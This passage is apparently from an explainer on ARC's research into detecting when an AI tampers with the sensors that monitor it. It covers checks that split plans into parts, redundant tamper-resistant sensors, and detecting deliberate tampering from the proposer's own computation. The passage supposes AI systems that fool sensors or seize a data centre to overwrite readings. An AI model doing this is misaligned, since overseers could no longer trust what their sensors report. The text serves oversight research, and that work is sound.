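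Honest plans can fail this check too. If a thief tries to hack both cameras and the AI defends them, leaving out half of the defence also produces conflicting pictures. A plan to hire one person to do all the tampering can't be split in half unless the check can also remove parts of what that person would do. The check therefore needs a good way to divide a plan into parts, which again raises the problem of choosing the right level of detail.

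### If distinguishing mechanisms fails

ARC discusses three fallbacks in case no general method can distinguish mechanisms. The most direct is to make sensors so hard to tamper with that doing the task properly is easier. People could install many redundant sensors and have other AI systems look for weaknesses in them. They would need a way to judge whether a particular set of recorded actions and observations might involve tampering, so that they could reject anything suspicious, but they would not need a sensor that always reports the truth. They could also watch for attempts to build or hire another agent to do the tampering.

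Christiano has two reservations about this approach. Sensor readings are ultimately records in a data centre, so an AI that took control of it could replace them. The approach would also rely solely on the defenders' physical advantage to restrain highly capable systems that would tamper if they could, and one mistaken assumption or outside shock might end that advantage.

A second fallback requires only that sensors be too robust to fool by accident. A system that proposes plans could then tamper with them only by aiming to, and perhaps its own computation would reveal that aim even if the model that predicts the sensors cannot distinguish the two cases. Carmichael numbers illustrate the hope. Below 10¹⁵ there is only one for about every 280 million primes, so a random search would almost never find one. But they can be built deliberately by multiplying 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 whenever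 all three are prime. With k = 1, this gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. A program that used this method would have the factors in its own computation, even though the Fermat test does not use them. ARC regards showing that the proposer can distinguish deliberate tampering from honest work as the main obstacle, since a proposer might also find successful plans without distinguishing how they succeed.

The remaining fallback is to assume that a dangerous AI understands what it is doing, and then check that assumption. Researchers would have to define knowledge formally, design a detector for tampering that the AI knows about, and verify that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to apply. They might verify this by tracking how hard it is to train the AI to answer questions about the world honestly. If that became harder as systems grew more capable, it would be a sign that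 the assumption was starting to fail.
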